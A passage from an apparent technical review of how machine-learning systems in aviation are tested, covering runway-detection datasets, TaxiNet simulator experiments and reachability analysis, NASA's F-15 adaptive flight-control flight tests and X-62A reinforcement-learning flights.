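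The first detector found 57% of the Extended ODD runways even though its training treated them as background. It is good for safety that accuracy did not collapse at the ODD boundary, but this also means that a confident detection is no evidence that the aircraft is inside the ODD.

These scores also measure only the first of the three stages. Requiring 75% overlap lowers the first detector's score inside the ODD from 96.7% to 81.2%. For the 7-pixel runway at 6 kilometres, a correctly sized box that is one pixel off to the side overlaps the true box by only 74%. Such a box is good enough for cutting out the runway, but the detection score is a poor guide to how accurate the final position would be.

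### Real images recorded in flight

The joint study by Daedalean and the FAA covers the later stages. Balduzzi and colleagues used more than 200,000 real images recorded at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needs about 20 seconds to label an image, so labelling 200,000 takes over 1,100 hours. The FAA has continued to study machine-learning systems for aircraft, as in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

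Several groups of images were held out of training: random frames, whole approaches to runways that the network had trained on, and every approach to certain other runways. The table gives errors partway through training for two of the six quantities. The first is the distance in the image from the runway's threshold, the line where the runway begins, to the point where its sidelines would meet. The second is the angle between the sidelines. The last column gives the share of angle errors that were within the standard deviation the network estimated. That share should be about 68%.

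| Images held out | Threshold error, median | Threshold error, 95th percentile | Angle error, median | Within one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random real frames | 1.6 px | 18.3 px | 0.4° | 78% |
| Approaches in Florida | 1.8 px | 12.9 px | 0.4° | 75% |
| Approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 px | 31.9 px | 0.5° | 77% |
| Approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 px | 51.6 px | 0.9° | 42% |
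| All approaches to certain runways | 17.3 px | 312.5 px | 1.7° | 22% |
| Random synthetic frames | 0.8 px | 7.1 px | 0.1° | 87% |

The median threshold error was almost eleven times as large on a new runway as on frames from the random split. A new approach to a known runway had a much smaller effect in Florida and at Buochs, but a larger one at Brno. Testing only on the random split would have revealed almost none of these effects.

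These angle errors can be converted into height errors in metres. For example, an aircraft on a 3-degree path, 3 kilometres from a 30-metre-wide runway, is at a height of 157 metres, and the runway's sidelines meet at about 11 degrees in the image. If the software calculates height from that angle alone, an error of 0.4 degrees changes the calculated height by about 6 metres. An error of 1.7 degrees changes it by 21 to 29 metres, depending on whether the measured angle is too large or too small.

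The last column is, if anything, more worrying. On new runways, the network's errors grew much faster than its estimate of those errors, so a pilot or autopilot using that estimate would have relied too heavily on the network's output.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways and needed more varied data, a simpler design or stronger artificial variation in the training images. They also blurred parts of the images to see which ones affected the output. Blurring the runway usually increased the error far more than blurring the background, which is reassuring. At Buochs, though, the surroundings had more influence as the aircraft got closer.

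They disclose several limits of the study. The system was still in development, so they used the validation images instead of preparing a separate test set. The data had gaps, including runways wider than 50 metres, desert surroundings and poorer weather. When they calculated an illustrative guarantee on average error, they left out one runway because the network's errors there were clearly biased. This exclusion matters a great deal because a guarantee meant to cover new runways has to allow for runways with biased errors.

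### From synthetic images to real ones

In the Daedalean data, the median threshold error was twice as large on real frames as on synthetic ones. The network had trained on both kinds, so this difference does not measure how much worse a network trained only on synthetic images would perform on real ones. Part of the difference may also come from the labels, which are exact for synthetic images but include human error for real ones. The comparison still indicates that synthetic test images can be easier than real ones, and that testing on synthetic images alone would have given an overly optimistic result here.

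Ducoffe and colleagues define a more direct test, which trains a model on synthetic images of certain runways and tests it on real footage of the same runways. Keeping the runways the same separates the effect of the images from the effect of a new place. But 103 real frames are too few for a precise answer. Even if they were all independent, a detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. LARD 2.0 can't be used to measure the change from synthetic to real images, because all five of its sources are synthetic. Leaving one source out of training tests the change to another renderer, but not the noise, exposure and lens effects that a real camera adds.

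### The Florida flights

In March 2021 the Daedalean system guided a pilot through 18 approaches in Florida while FAA staff observed. Seven of these were to two runways at Vero Beach that the network had never trained on. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that it performed well on five of the seven, including some with the sun in the camera's view. On the other two, the system also detected a parallel runway and failed to settle on the intended one. Its uncertainty estimate was high, and it gave no guidance. The results are encouraging, but all seven approaches were at one airport, and the reference was a GPS track with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, too coarse to reveal small errors.

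Other failures had little to do with new runways. The database listed a slightly wrong runway width, which made the system underestimate both distance and altitude. Because the two errors were proportional, the calculated descent angle was still accurate to within 0.3 degrees. While cruising between airports, the system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway and briefly tracked it. FAA pilots reported that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. The component meant to reject unfamiliar inputs was not ready and was switched off for the flights.

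### Weather and successive images

Nobody designed these tests around a painted strip at the side of the runway. A split by airport might catch that failure by luck, if the strip appeared only at test airports and someone looked into the errors. More generally, researchers choose which changes to test, and their choice depends partly on what their tools can produce. Bougacha and colleagues kept LARD 2.0 to clear daylight partly because some of the sources can't render night or bad weather. (Dario and colleagues did test runway detection on deliberately corrupted images, to compare monitors.)

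Cappi and colleagues note that nobody can fully specify the conditions an aircraft may meet, so designers restrict the ODD until the list of conditions is manageable. They must then make sure that the system is off outside the ODD. Cappi and colleagues' own ODD assumes that the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector alone can hardly choose between parallel runways. Their dataset therefore excludes the situation in which the Daedalean system failed at Vero Beach, even though some airports have parallel runways.

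Tests on single images also don't show how long errors persist. In the Daedalean training data, errors in five of the six quantities stayed correlated for about three seconds, or some 18 images. Averaging over 18 images would reduce independent errors by a factor of about four, but it would not reduce an error that was the same in every image. The system's final stage smooths its estimates over time, and Balduzzi and colleagues simulated this by drawing a new random error for each image. Smoothing made the simulated estimates much steadier, but real errors that last for seconds would be harder to remove. The simulated aircraft also followed predetermined flight paths, so a wrong estimate could not change where it flew.

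## Simulator experiments: a network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

A simulator can test the network in a closed loop, which stored images cannot provide. The network's estimates steer a simulated aircraft, and the simulator renders the next image from the aircraft's new position. A well-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Like the taxiing system described earlier, it has a wing camera, a network that estimates position and heading, and a handwritten steering controller. Boeing required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

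Several networks are called TaxiNet. Boeing has had more than one version, and university groups have trained their own, some for images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The networks share a task and a layout but have different weights, so a failure found in one version may not occur in another.

### Testing without knowing the training images

In the study by Fremont and colleagues, team members at Boeing gave a trained network to testers at Berkeley without describing its training images, so the testers did not know what those images left out. After drawing their first conclusions, the testers learned how Boeing had trained the network, trained a copy themselves and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the figures below come from the repeat.

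They used falsification, an automated search for conditions in which a system breaks its stated requirement. For each run, a program chose a starting point within 8 metres of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres along the runway, with a heading within 30 degrees of the runway's direction. It also chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six types of cloud and, in a third of runs, some rain. The network then steered the aircraft for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane.

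Many runs began outside the 1.5-metre limit, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. They scored each run by its margin, which for this requirement works out as

$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10\le t\le 30}|p(t)|$$

where $p(t)$ is the distance from the centreline in metres after $t$ seconds. A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a score of −30 means that the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres away. The score tells the testers how close a successful run came to failing, which a simple pass or fail would not.

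In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. In the remaining 36% or so, it stayed on the runway but strayed too far from the centreline or took too long to reach it. These rates depend on the mix of starting points the testers chose. An aircraft in service would rarely start 8 metres from the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it, so its failure rate could be much lower, though it could be higher at an airport with many runway intersections.

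### Isolating the causes

Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against each condition. In the late morning almost every run met the requirement, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline, which they attributed to dim light. The starting distance along the runway made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres. In the simulated images, the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings.

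The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am, results were much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm they were worse under the clear sky. Brightness alone could not be the reason, because the network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The testers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

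To check this explanation, the researchers fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They ran one set of tests with X-Plane's shadows on and another with them off. The scores fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared with shadows off. This is better evidence than the plots, since only the shadows differed between the two sets. The swap described earlier, which gave the steering controller true positions and headings, ruled out the controller as the cause in a similar way.

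The testers also suspected that a tyre mark on the runway might have an effect, so they added one in varying positions. They removed it when they found that its effect was negligible.

### Working back from the runway's edge

Random runs are a slow way to find dangerous starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal calculated the whole set of them at once with reachability analysis. The runway in their study extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. For each starting state $x$, meaning a position and a heading, they wanted the aircraft's smallest distance to the runway's edge during the run. If that distance is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway.

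The calculation works backwards. Let $V_k(x)$ be the smallest distance to the edge over the next $k$ short time steps, and $x'$ the state in which the network's steering leaves the aircraft after one of them. Then, in a simplified form with separate steps,

$$V_0(x) = 10-|p|, \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min\{\,10-|p|,\; V_k(x')\,\}$$

Each state takes its value from the state that follows it, so the simulator has to render only one image per state, however many runs pass through that state. Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of 101 sideways positions, 101 distances along a 150-metre stretch and 101 headings, or about 1.03 million states. The work took about 6.5 hours, and they estimated that simulating a run from every state, at six seconds a run, would have taken 67.5 days.

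They repeated the calculation for an imaginary network with perfect estimates. Even with this network, the aircraft leaves the runway from some states, because it is too close to the edge and pointing outwards, with no room to turn. Any further unsafe states are due to the real network's errors. There were more of these to the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway.

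Chakraborty and Bansal found the painted side strip described earlier by simulating a run from inside an unexpected bulge, near 110 metres, in the map of unsafe states. Besides covering the strip, they blended it into night images at different strengths, and the error in the estimated distance fell as the strip became fainter. They also compared the maps for morning and night, and so found the place, 190 metres along, where the aircraft ran off only in the dark.

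A map of this kind covers one runway at one time of day. In the 2024 follow-up, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a second neural network to approximate the distances, which allowed them to include three times of day and two kinds of sky in about 15 hours of computing. They trained a separate approximation for each of five runways because training one for all five was unstable. On the runway they examined most closely, neither cloud nor the aircraft's evening shadow had much effect. This differs from what Fremont and colleagues found with a different version of TaxiNet. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the small effect of cloud to a step that averages the image before the network processes it.

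### Retraining on the failures

Once testers know where a network fails, they can retrain it on similar cases. Fremont and colleagues first generated a new training set of the same size as the old one, using the same random conditions as in their tests. They made another with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws. Neither set removed the problem at the intersection, so they made one in which half the images, instead of a fifth, came from the 400-metre stretch around it. They also added images from the start of the runway, another weak spot.

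| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, more of the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining also made the results consistent across times of day. With the last training set, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Along the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the other two new sets.

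On about 4,000 runs, the new networks' rates of 0.6% and 0.5% amount to 24 and 20 departures, which are too close to tell apart. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test runs, but Fremont and colleagues report only one network for each training set. Because of underspecification, a different random seed might have given a different result, so the even spread of images may not account for all of the improvement. The new training images also came from the same simulator and the same mix of conditions as the test runs, so the improvement shows that the network could learn these conditions but not how it would do in others.

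Adding images to an existing set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network in the table's second row and trained it further with 20% more images. Before the extra training, the aircraft met the requirement in 82% of runs. This rose to 85% when the extra images came from the general mix, but fell to 73% when they all came from the intersection. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the extra images may have shifted the training mix so far towards the intersection that the network became less accurate elsewhere.

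Chakraborty and colleagues found something similar. They took failure images from one runway, in the morning and at night, and added them to the original training data. To give these images enough weight they had to repeat them, while keeping enough ordinary images to stop the network from losing what it had already learned. The set of unsafe starting states shrank by 20%, and in 125 random runs at another airport, Atlanta, the network's estimation error fell by 10%. Some starting states at Atlanta were nevertheless worse than before, and the aircraft still failed at a place where another runway merges from the right, a feature missing from the added images. (They also used the failures to train an alarm that triggers a backup controller.)

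### Error per image and failure per run

Measuring the error on a set of labelled images takes less work than running simulator experiments, but the two may not give the same answer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports the error of one Boeing version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images. On average, its distance estimate was off by 1.185 metres and its heading estimate by 7.86 degrees.

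Whether a heading error of that size matters depends on its direction from one image to the next. Suppose that the distance estimate is perfect and that the heading estimate is always 7.86 degrees too far to the right. With the steering formula given earlier, the aircraft settles where the two terms cancel:

$$0 = -0.74\,p - 0.44\times 7.86 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx -4.7 \text{ metres}$$

It then rolls along at a steady distance from the centreline, more than three times what Boeing allowed. If a network has the same average error but the error switches between left and right with every image, several times a second, the steering twitches by about 3.5 degrees each way and the aircraft stays close to the line.

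Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's error rates on individual images to calculate the risk over a whole run. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three (left, straight and right). The network's estimate fell in the wrong band for 38% of positions and 30% of headings. They then replaced the camera and the network with a random draw with the same odds, and calculated the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn by more than 35 degrees.

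The published model is simple enough to follow by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. There is a 27% chance that the estimates lead to a right turn, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the next estimates have a 3.7% chance of leading to another right turn, which breaks the heading limit. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, and other paths to failure within two steps are too unlikely to matter. So although heading estimates are in the wrong band almost a third of the time, only about one run in 100 fails within two steps, because the controller usually gets a chance to correct.

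That result depends on errors being independent from one image to the next. Real errors can persist across images, as they did near the painted strip and in the Daedalean landing data. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images never changes, so their calculation excludes distribution shift. They list the fixed mix and the need for representative images as assumptions to relax in future work.

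Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two measures by marking every starting state where the estimation error exceeded a threshold, then checking these against the states from which the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft taxied normally from some states with large errors, because later steering corrected the mistake, and it left the runway from some states where the error was small. Changing the threshold did not make the two sets match.

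Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) reached mostly similar conclusions about self-driving systems in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* Tests on stored images missed many of the safety violations that appeared when the network drove. Unlike in the taxiing study, large errors on stored images always led to severe violations. This difference may be due to how much room each vehicle had to recover, though the two studies also differ in almost every other way. Ul Haq and colleagues could not identify any situations in which tests on stored images could adequately replace tests with the network driving.

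Developers can also train a network on what happens over a whole run. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with a taxiing network that copied a conventional controller. They retrained it with a penalty on how quickly the range of positions the aircraft might reach widened from step to step, and trained it more often on the starting states that were hardest to keep safe. In simulated runs of 200 steps, the retrained network followed the centreline about as well as networks trained by trial and error. The researchers used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels and list the low resolution among the method's main limitations.

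### What a search leaves open

A single failed run proves that a system can fail, but successful runs prove much less because the search may not have reached the conditions that cause failure. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to find the side-strip failure once. At that rate, a tester would have a 50% chance of missing it in 100 runs and a 0.1% chance of missing it in 1,000. For a failure 100 times as rare, the chance of missing it in 1,000 runs would be 93%.

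Guided searches are better at finding failures. Fremont and colleagues used one that gradually moves its choices towards conditions that have caused failures. After about 1,200 runs, 79% of its starting points lay between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, so it had found the intersection without anyone having to inspect a plot. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes a taxiing aircraft fail, and reports that it found failures with likelier disturbances than the comparison methods did. But a guided search concentrates on the failures it has already found and can neglect others. The share of its runs that fail also can't be used as a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks difficult conditions.

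The reachability map covers every state on the grid, but neighbouring grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, and the calculation fills in everything between them. It also assumes a constant taxi speed of 5 metres per second. More importantly, as with the landing images, each method varies only what its designers chose. Fremont and colleagues varied six quantities on one runway, and these did not include other aircraft, snow, worn paint or a dirty lens. Researchers who want a proof instead of a search often replace the camera with a learned image generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still use taxiing as a standard test problem for such proofs.

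The simulator also limits what these experiments can show. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so Fremont and colleagues could not test drizzle. A real camera shakes, and its exposure changes when the aircraft turns towards the sun. Real tyres slip on a wet surface, but the equations of motion that Chakraborty and Bansal used include neither slip nor wind. Their network had learned from X-Plane images, so testing it in X-Plane did not measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the real aircraft, sensors and weather.

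Some failures may also be artefacts of the simulator. An intersection that hides the centreline in X-Plane might look different on real asphalt, and engineers could end up working on a fault that real cameras would never produce. Repeating the tests in another simulator would help identify such cases. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) moves the centreline task to another simulator, Gazebo, but replaces the aircraft with a small wheeled robot, so it cannot show how a Caravan would behave. Chakraborty and colleagues note that real measurements could replace the simulated images, but this would mean using expensive hardware in situations where a failure is dangerous.

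## Flight tests of networks that command the aircraft

A flight test replaces the simulator's equations with a real aircraft, so it can reveal errors in those equations. Networks that issue flight commands usually take in measurements such as pitch rate and angle of attack instead of images, so painted strips and shadows don't affect them. They have trouble when the aircraft responds to its controls differently than the network's designers expected. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project studied this problem on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, starting in 1999. The project flew one network with weights fixed on the ground and, later, others whose weights kept changing in flight.

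### The wrong engine nozzles

*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes the fixed network as a compact substitute for a set of aerodynamic tables. The network took in the aircraft's speed, angle of attack, sideslip and control-surface positions, and produced stability and control derivatives. These are numbers that describe effects such as how strongly the air pushes the nose up or down for each extra degree of angle of attack. A conventional controller used them to calculate how far to move the control surfaces.

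The engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They discovered this only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled worse in pitch than it should have. A test set drawn from the same data would have contained the same error, so the network could have scored almost perfectly on it. This was a shift in $P(y \mid x)$, because the correct outputs for the same speeds and angles differed from those in the training data.

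When the project restarted in 2001, the team left the faulty network in place to find out whether the aircraft could detect the error itself. They added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and a second network that stored the corrections for each flight condition. In the 2003 flights, the team only recorded the second network's output and did not let it control the aircraft.

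During a 15-second automated manoeuvre that moved the control surfaces at different frequencies, the algorithm changed the derivative of pitching moment with respect to angle of attack by more than 50%. Two such manoeuvres gave nearly the same correction. Williams-Hayes then added the pitch corrections to the simulator, which brought its response closer to the one measured in flight. The predicted handling also improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best category. These results are good evidence that the corrections were right, but not that the aircraft would have behaved well if the network had applied them in flight.

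The algorithm originally estimated 26 derivatives, but the team cut this to 13 and left the other 13 at the values from the faulty network. A pilot's commands move several surfaces together, which makes it hard to tell which surface caused which part of the motion. The painted strip at a fixed distance from the centreline posed the same problem.

### Learning while flying

For flights that began in early 2006, NASA gave a learning network direct influence on the controls. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with the motion of an ideal aircraft and corrected the difference, and the network added a further correction. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe it as essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. It had 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw, compared with the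 two million or so in the taxiing network. With inputs $b_i$, weights $w_i$ and an error signal $e$, the correction and the learning rule are, in simplified form,

$$u = \sum_i w_i b_i, \qquad \dot w_i = -G\,(e\,b_i + L\,|e|\,w_i)$$

$G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. If the nose keeps pitching whenever the pilot commands a roll, the pitch error and the roll command tend to occur together. Their product keeps pushing one weight in the same direction, and the network gradually adds a pitch command that cancels the unwanted motion. The computer updated the weights 80 times a second.

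The engineers added a dead zone, which treated error signals below a threshold as zero, so that the network would not react to every small error. They flew an undamaged aircraft in the simulator, measured the errors during moderately aggressive manoeuvres, and set the thresholds at 120% of those errors.

The tests simulated two failures on an undamaged F-15. One froze the left stabilator, half of the movable tail surface that provides most of the control in pitch and roll. A command to pitch then produced only half the usual pitching moment and also made the aircraft roll. The other changed the response of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that normally move with the angle of attack. Software multiplied their normal response by a number between 1 (no change) and −1.75, and the aircraft became less stable as that number fell.

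### The limits around the network

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, list the conditions under which the network could stay connected. The team could select a narrower or a wider envelope, and if the aircraft left it, control returned to the conventional system. Some of the limits were:

| Quantity | Narrower envelope | Wider envelope |
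| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

The altitude limit alone kept the network away from take-off and landing, where a pilot has the least time to recover.

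These limits were not enough to protect the aircraft. The network ran on a single computer, with no duplicate to check it, and the engineers worried most about a sudden command to move a control surface as far as it would go. In simulation, the envelope check disconnected the network at 6 g after such a command, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A similar command in roll caused unacceptable sideways acceleration, but the aircraft never reached the limit that would have triggered the check.

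Larson and colleagues therefore added a second check with a moving band of permitted commands. Inside the band, the network's command could change as fast as the surfaces could move. The band itself drifted only slowly towards the current command. If the command pressed against the edge, learning stopped, and after a tenth of a second in pitch or a quarter of a second in roll the conventional system took over. This kept the same simulated fault to about 2.3 g. With the largest simulated failures, though, the check sometimes disconnected the network within a few time steps, so it was most likely to remove the network in the cases where the aircraft needed the most help. (Replaying a human pilot's inputs in place of programmed ones got round this in the simulations, because the pilot compensated for some of the damage.)

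### Where learning helped

The network did best on the loss of stability. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports two stability margins calculated from flight measurements. The gain margin in the table, converted here from decibels, is how far the strength of the control response could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the system could tolerate.

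| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no learning | Gain margin, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

At −1.5, learning more than doubled both margins. Measured as time, the phase margin increased less, from about 0.15 seconds of extra delay without learning to 0.21 seconds with it, because the learning system also responded faster.

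However, the weights kept changing with each set of manoeuvres, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, one weight reached its programmed limit. The aircraft followed the ideal response more closely after the second run, but the control response had become stronger, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that this could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule contained a term for tracking error but none for stability margin, so it would keep reducing the margin to improve tracking until the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth calculated the margins in the table with the weights fixed at their average values from the test, so they describe a fixed system even though the real one was still changing.

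### Where learning made handling worse

The frozen stabilator gave a different result. Two test pilots flew close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10. An undamaged aircraft scored 2 for precise position-keeping. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for the same task with the stabilator frozen:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
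| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At its normal setting | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

A rating of 7 means major deficiencies. In both of those cases, Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the aircraft responds late to the pilot's corrections and each correction adds to the next swing. Pilot A had no oscillation and liked the change in pitch. With the stabilator 2 degrees from normal, the network reduced the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency.

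To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a linear model of the aircraft. In the case they examined, most of the unusual roll response came from one pitch-network weight, which fed roll commands into pitch. This weight reduced unwanted pitching, which increased when the weight was set to zero. However, the roll network had not made a matching change. In the model, roll behaviour became normal when one roll weight was moved from −0.15 to −0.5, but in flight that weight had hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead-zone threshold had been set for an undamaged aircraft and was wrong for the damaged one the network was meant to control.

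The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 between the first attempt and a later one, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because practice had a large effect and accounts for some of the network's small apparent benefit. It may also have affected what the network learned, since moving the stick diagonally makes pitch and roll change together.

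In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identified a deeper problem in the design. One of the network's inputs came from the conventional controller's error correction, which the controller computed from the same error that drove the learning. If such an input is $b = ke$, with $k$ positive, then the product $e\,b$ in the learning rule is $ke^2$, which is never negative. Apart from the effect of the $L$ term, the weight can then grow in only one direction. The link between the network and the flight computer also added a delay of four or five steps (0.05 to 0.06 seconds), so every stick movement created an error that learning could not remove. As the weight grew, the response became too strong and the aircraft oscillated, which made the weight grow faster.

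They removed that input, gave each axis a single, smaller dead zone, slowed the learning during large commands and made unused weights decay. When the aircraft rolled from one bank angle to another with the stabilator jammed, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without learning, at least as large with the first network, and 7 with the redesigned one. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one.

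The averages are based on very few ratings. The average of 5 is consistent with a 3 from Pilot A and a 7 from Pilot B, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. On another reported flight, the redesign improved the ratings by one point instead of two. The measured roll errors are better evidence of improvement than the pilots' ratings. However, the engineers made the redesign after studying this failure in detail, so these results don't show how well it would handle a failure they had not studied.

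### Reinforcement learning on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can make it handle like other aircraft. Several of the programs flown on it were developed with reinforcement learning, in which a network controls a simulated aircraft and receives a score for the outcome, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training is done almost entirely in simulation because it needs far more attempts than any real aircraft could fly. A network trained this way can learn to depend on quirks of the simulator that raise its score.

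The flights followed a simulated dogfighting contest run by DARPA. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the program that finished second, which chose between several networks trained for different parts of a fight and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a program that beat a human pilot in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training fights. The simulated contest was therefore an easier problem than fighting in the air.

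DARPA (2023) announced that four organisations, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had flown different algorithms on the X-62A in December 2022. By using the X-62A, the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more. The opponents in those first flights were simulated. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the algorithms had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

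By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights, and the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case they had to take over, but Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither DARPA nor the research laboratory told The Washington Times who had won.

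Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, acknowledged some differences between simulation and flight, according to Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from simulation dogfighting F-16s to real flight*. The F-15 reports are much more informative, because they give the size of the errors and trace them to individual weights. The pace of software changes suggests that the differences mattered, or at least that the team learned something from most flights. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that they retrained the AI daily and updated the aircraft overnight so it could fly again the next morning.

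Rapid updates are a sensible way to develop a controller, but they weaken the flight record as evidence about any one version. A new version might lose some of the last one's good behaviour in conditions that nobody has retested. Extra training on intersection images, for example, lowered the taxiing network's success rate. It is also unclear how much of the software was learned. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes using reinforcement learning "where appropriate", and the software that Johns Hopkins APL wrote to connect each team's program to the aircraft is a separate component with its own changes.

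### Later X-62A flights

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, lists what the X-62A's tests had not yet covered: real-world sensors, contested environments, opponents that don't cooperate, and any mission other than air combat. A network that receives another aircraft's exact position by data link is never exposed to the distribution shift that occurs when a target disappears behind cloud or a sensor locks on to the wrong object.

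Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School have since removed part of the first restriction. In flights in April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and sent its data directly to an AI program that steered the aircraft. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that, according to Lockheed Martin, earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information. The flights show that an AI program can steer an aircraft using data from a real sensor. Because they involved one sensor and one type of target, they provide little evidence of how often the sensor would mislead the network in other conditions.

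Lockheed Martin also tested AI that evades missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that engineers tested updates in hours and could use lessons from live flight in the AI's development. Williams-Hayes did something similar on a smaller scale in the F-15 project by feeding measured derivatives into the simulator. Such a correction helps only in conditions where someone has flown and taken measurements, and the simulator's predictions for other conditions are still guesses.

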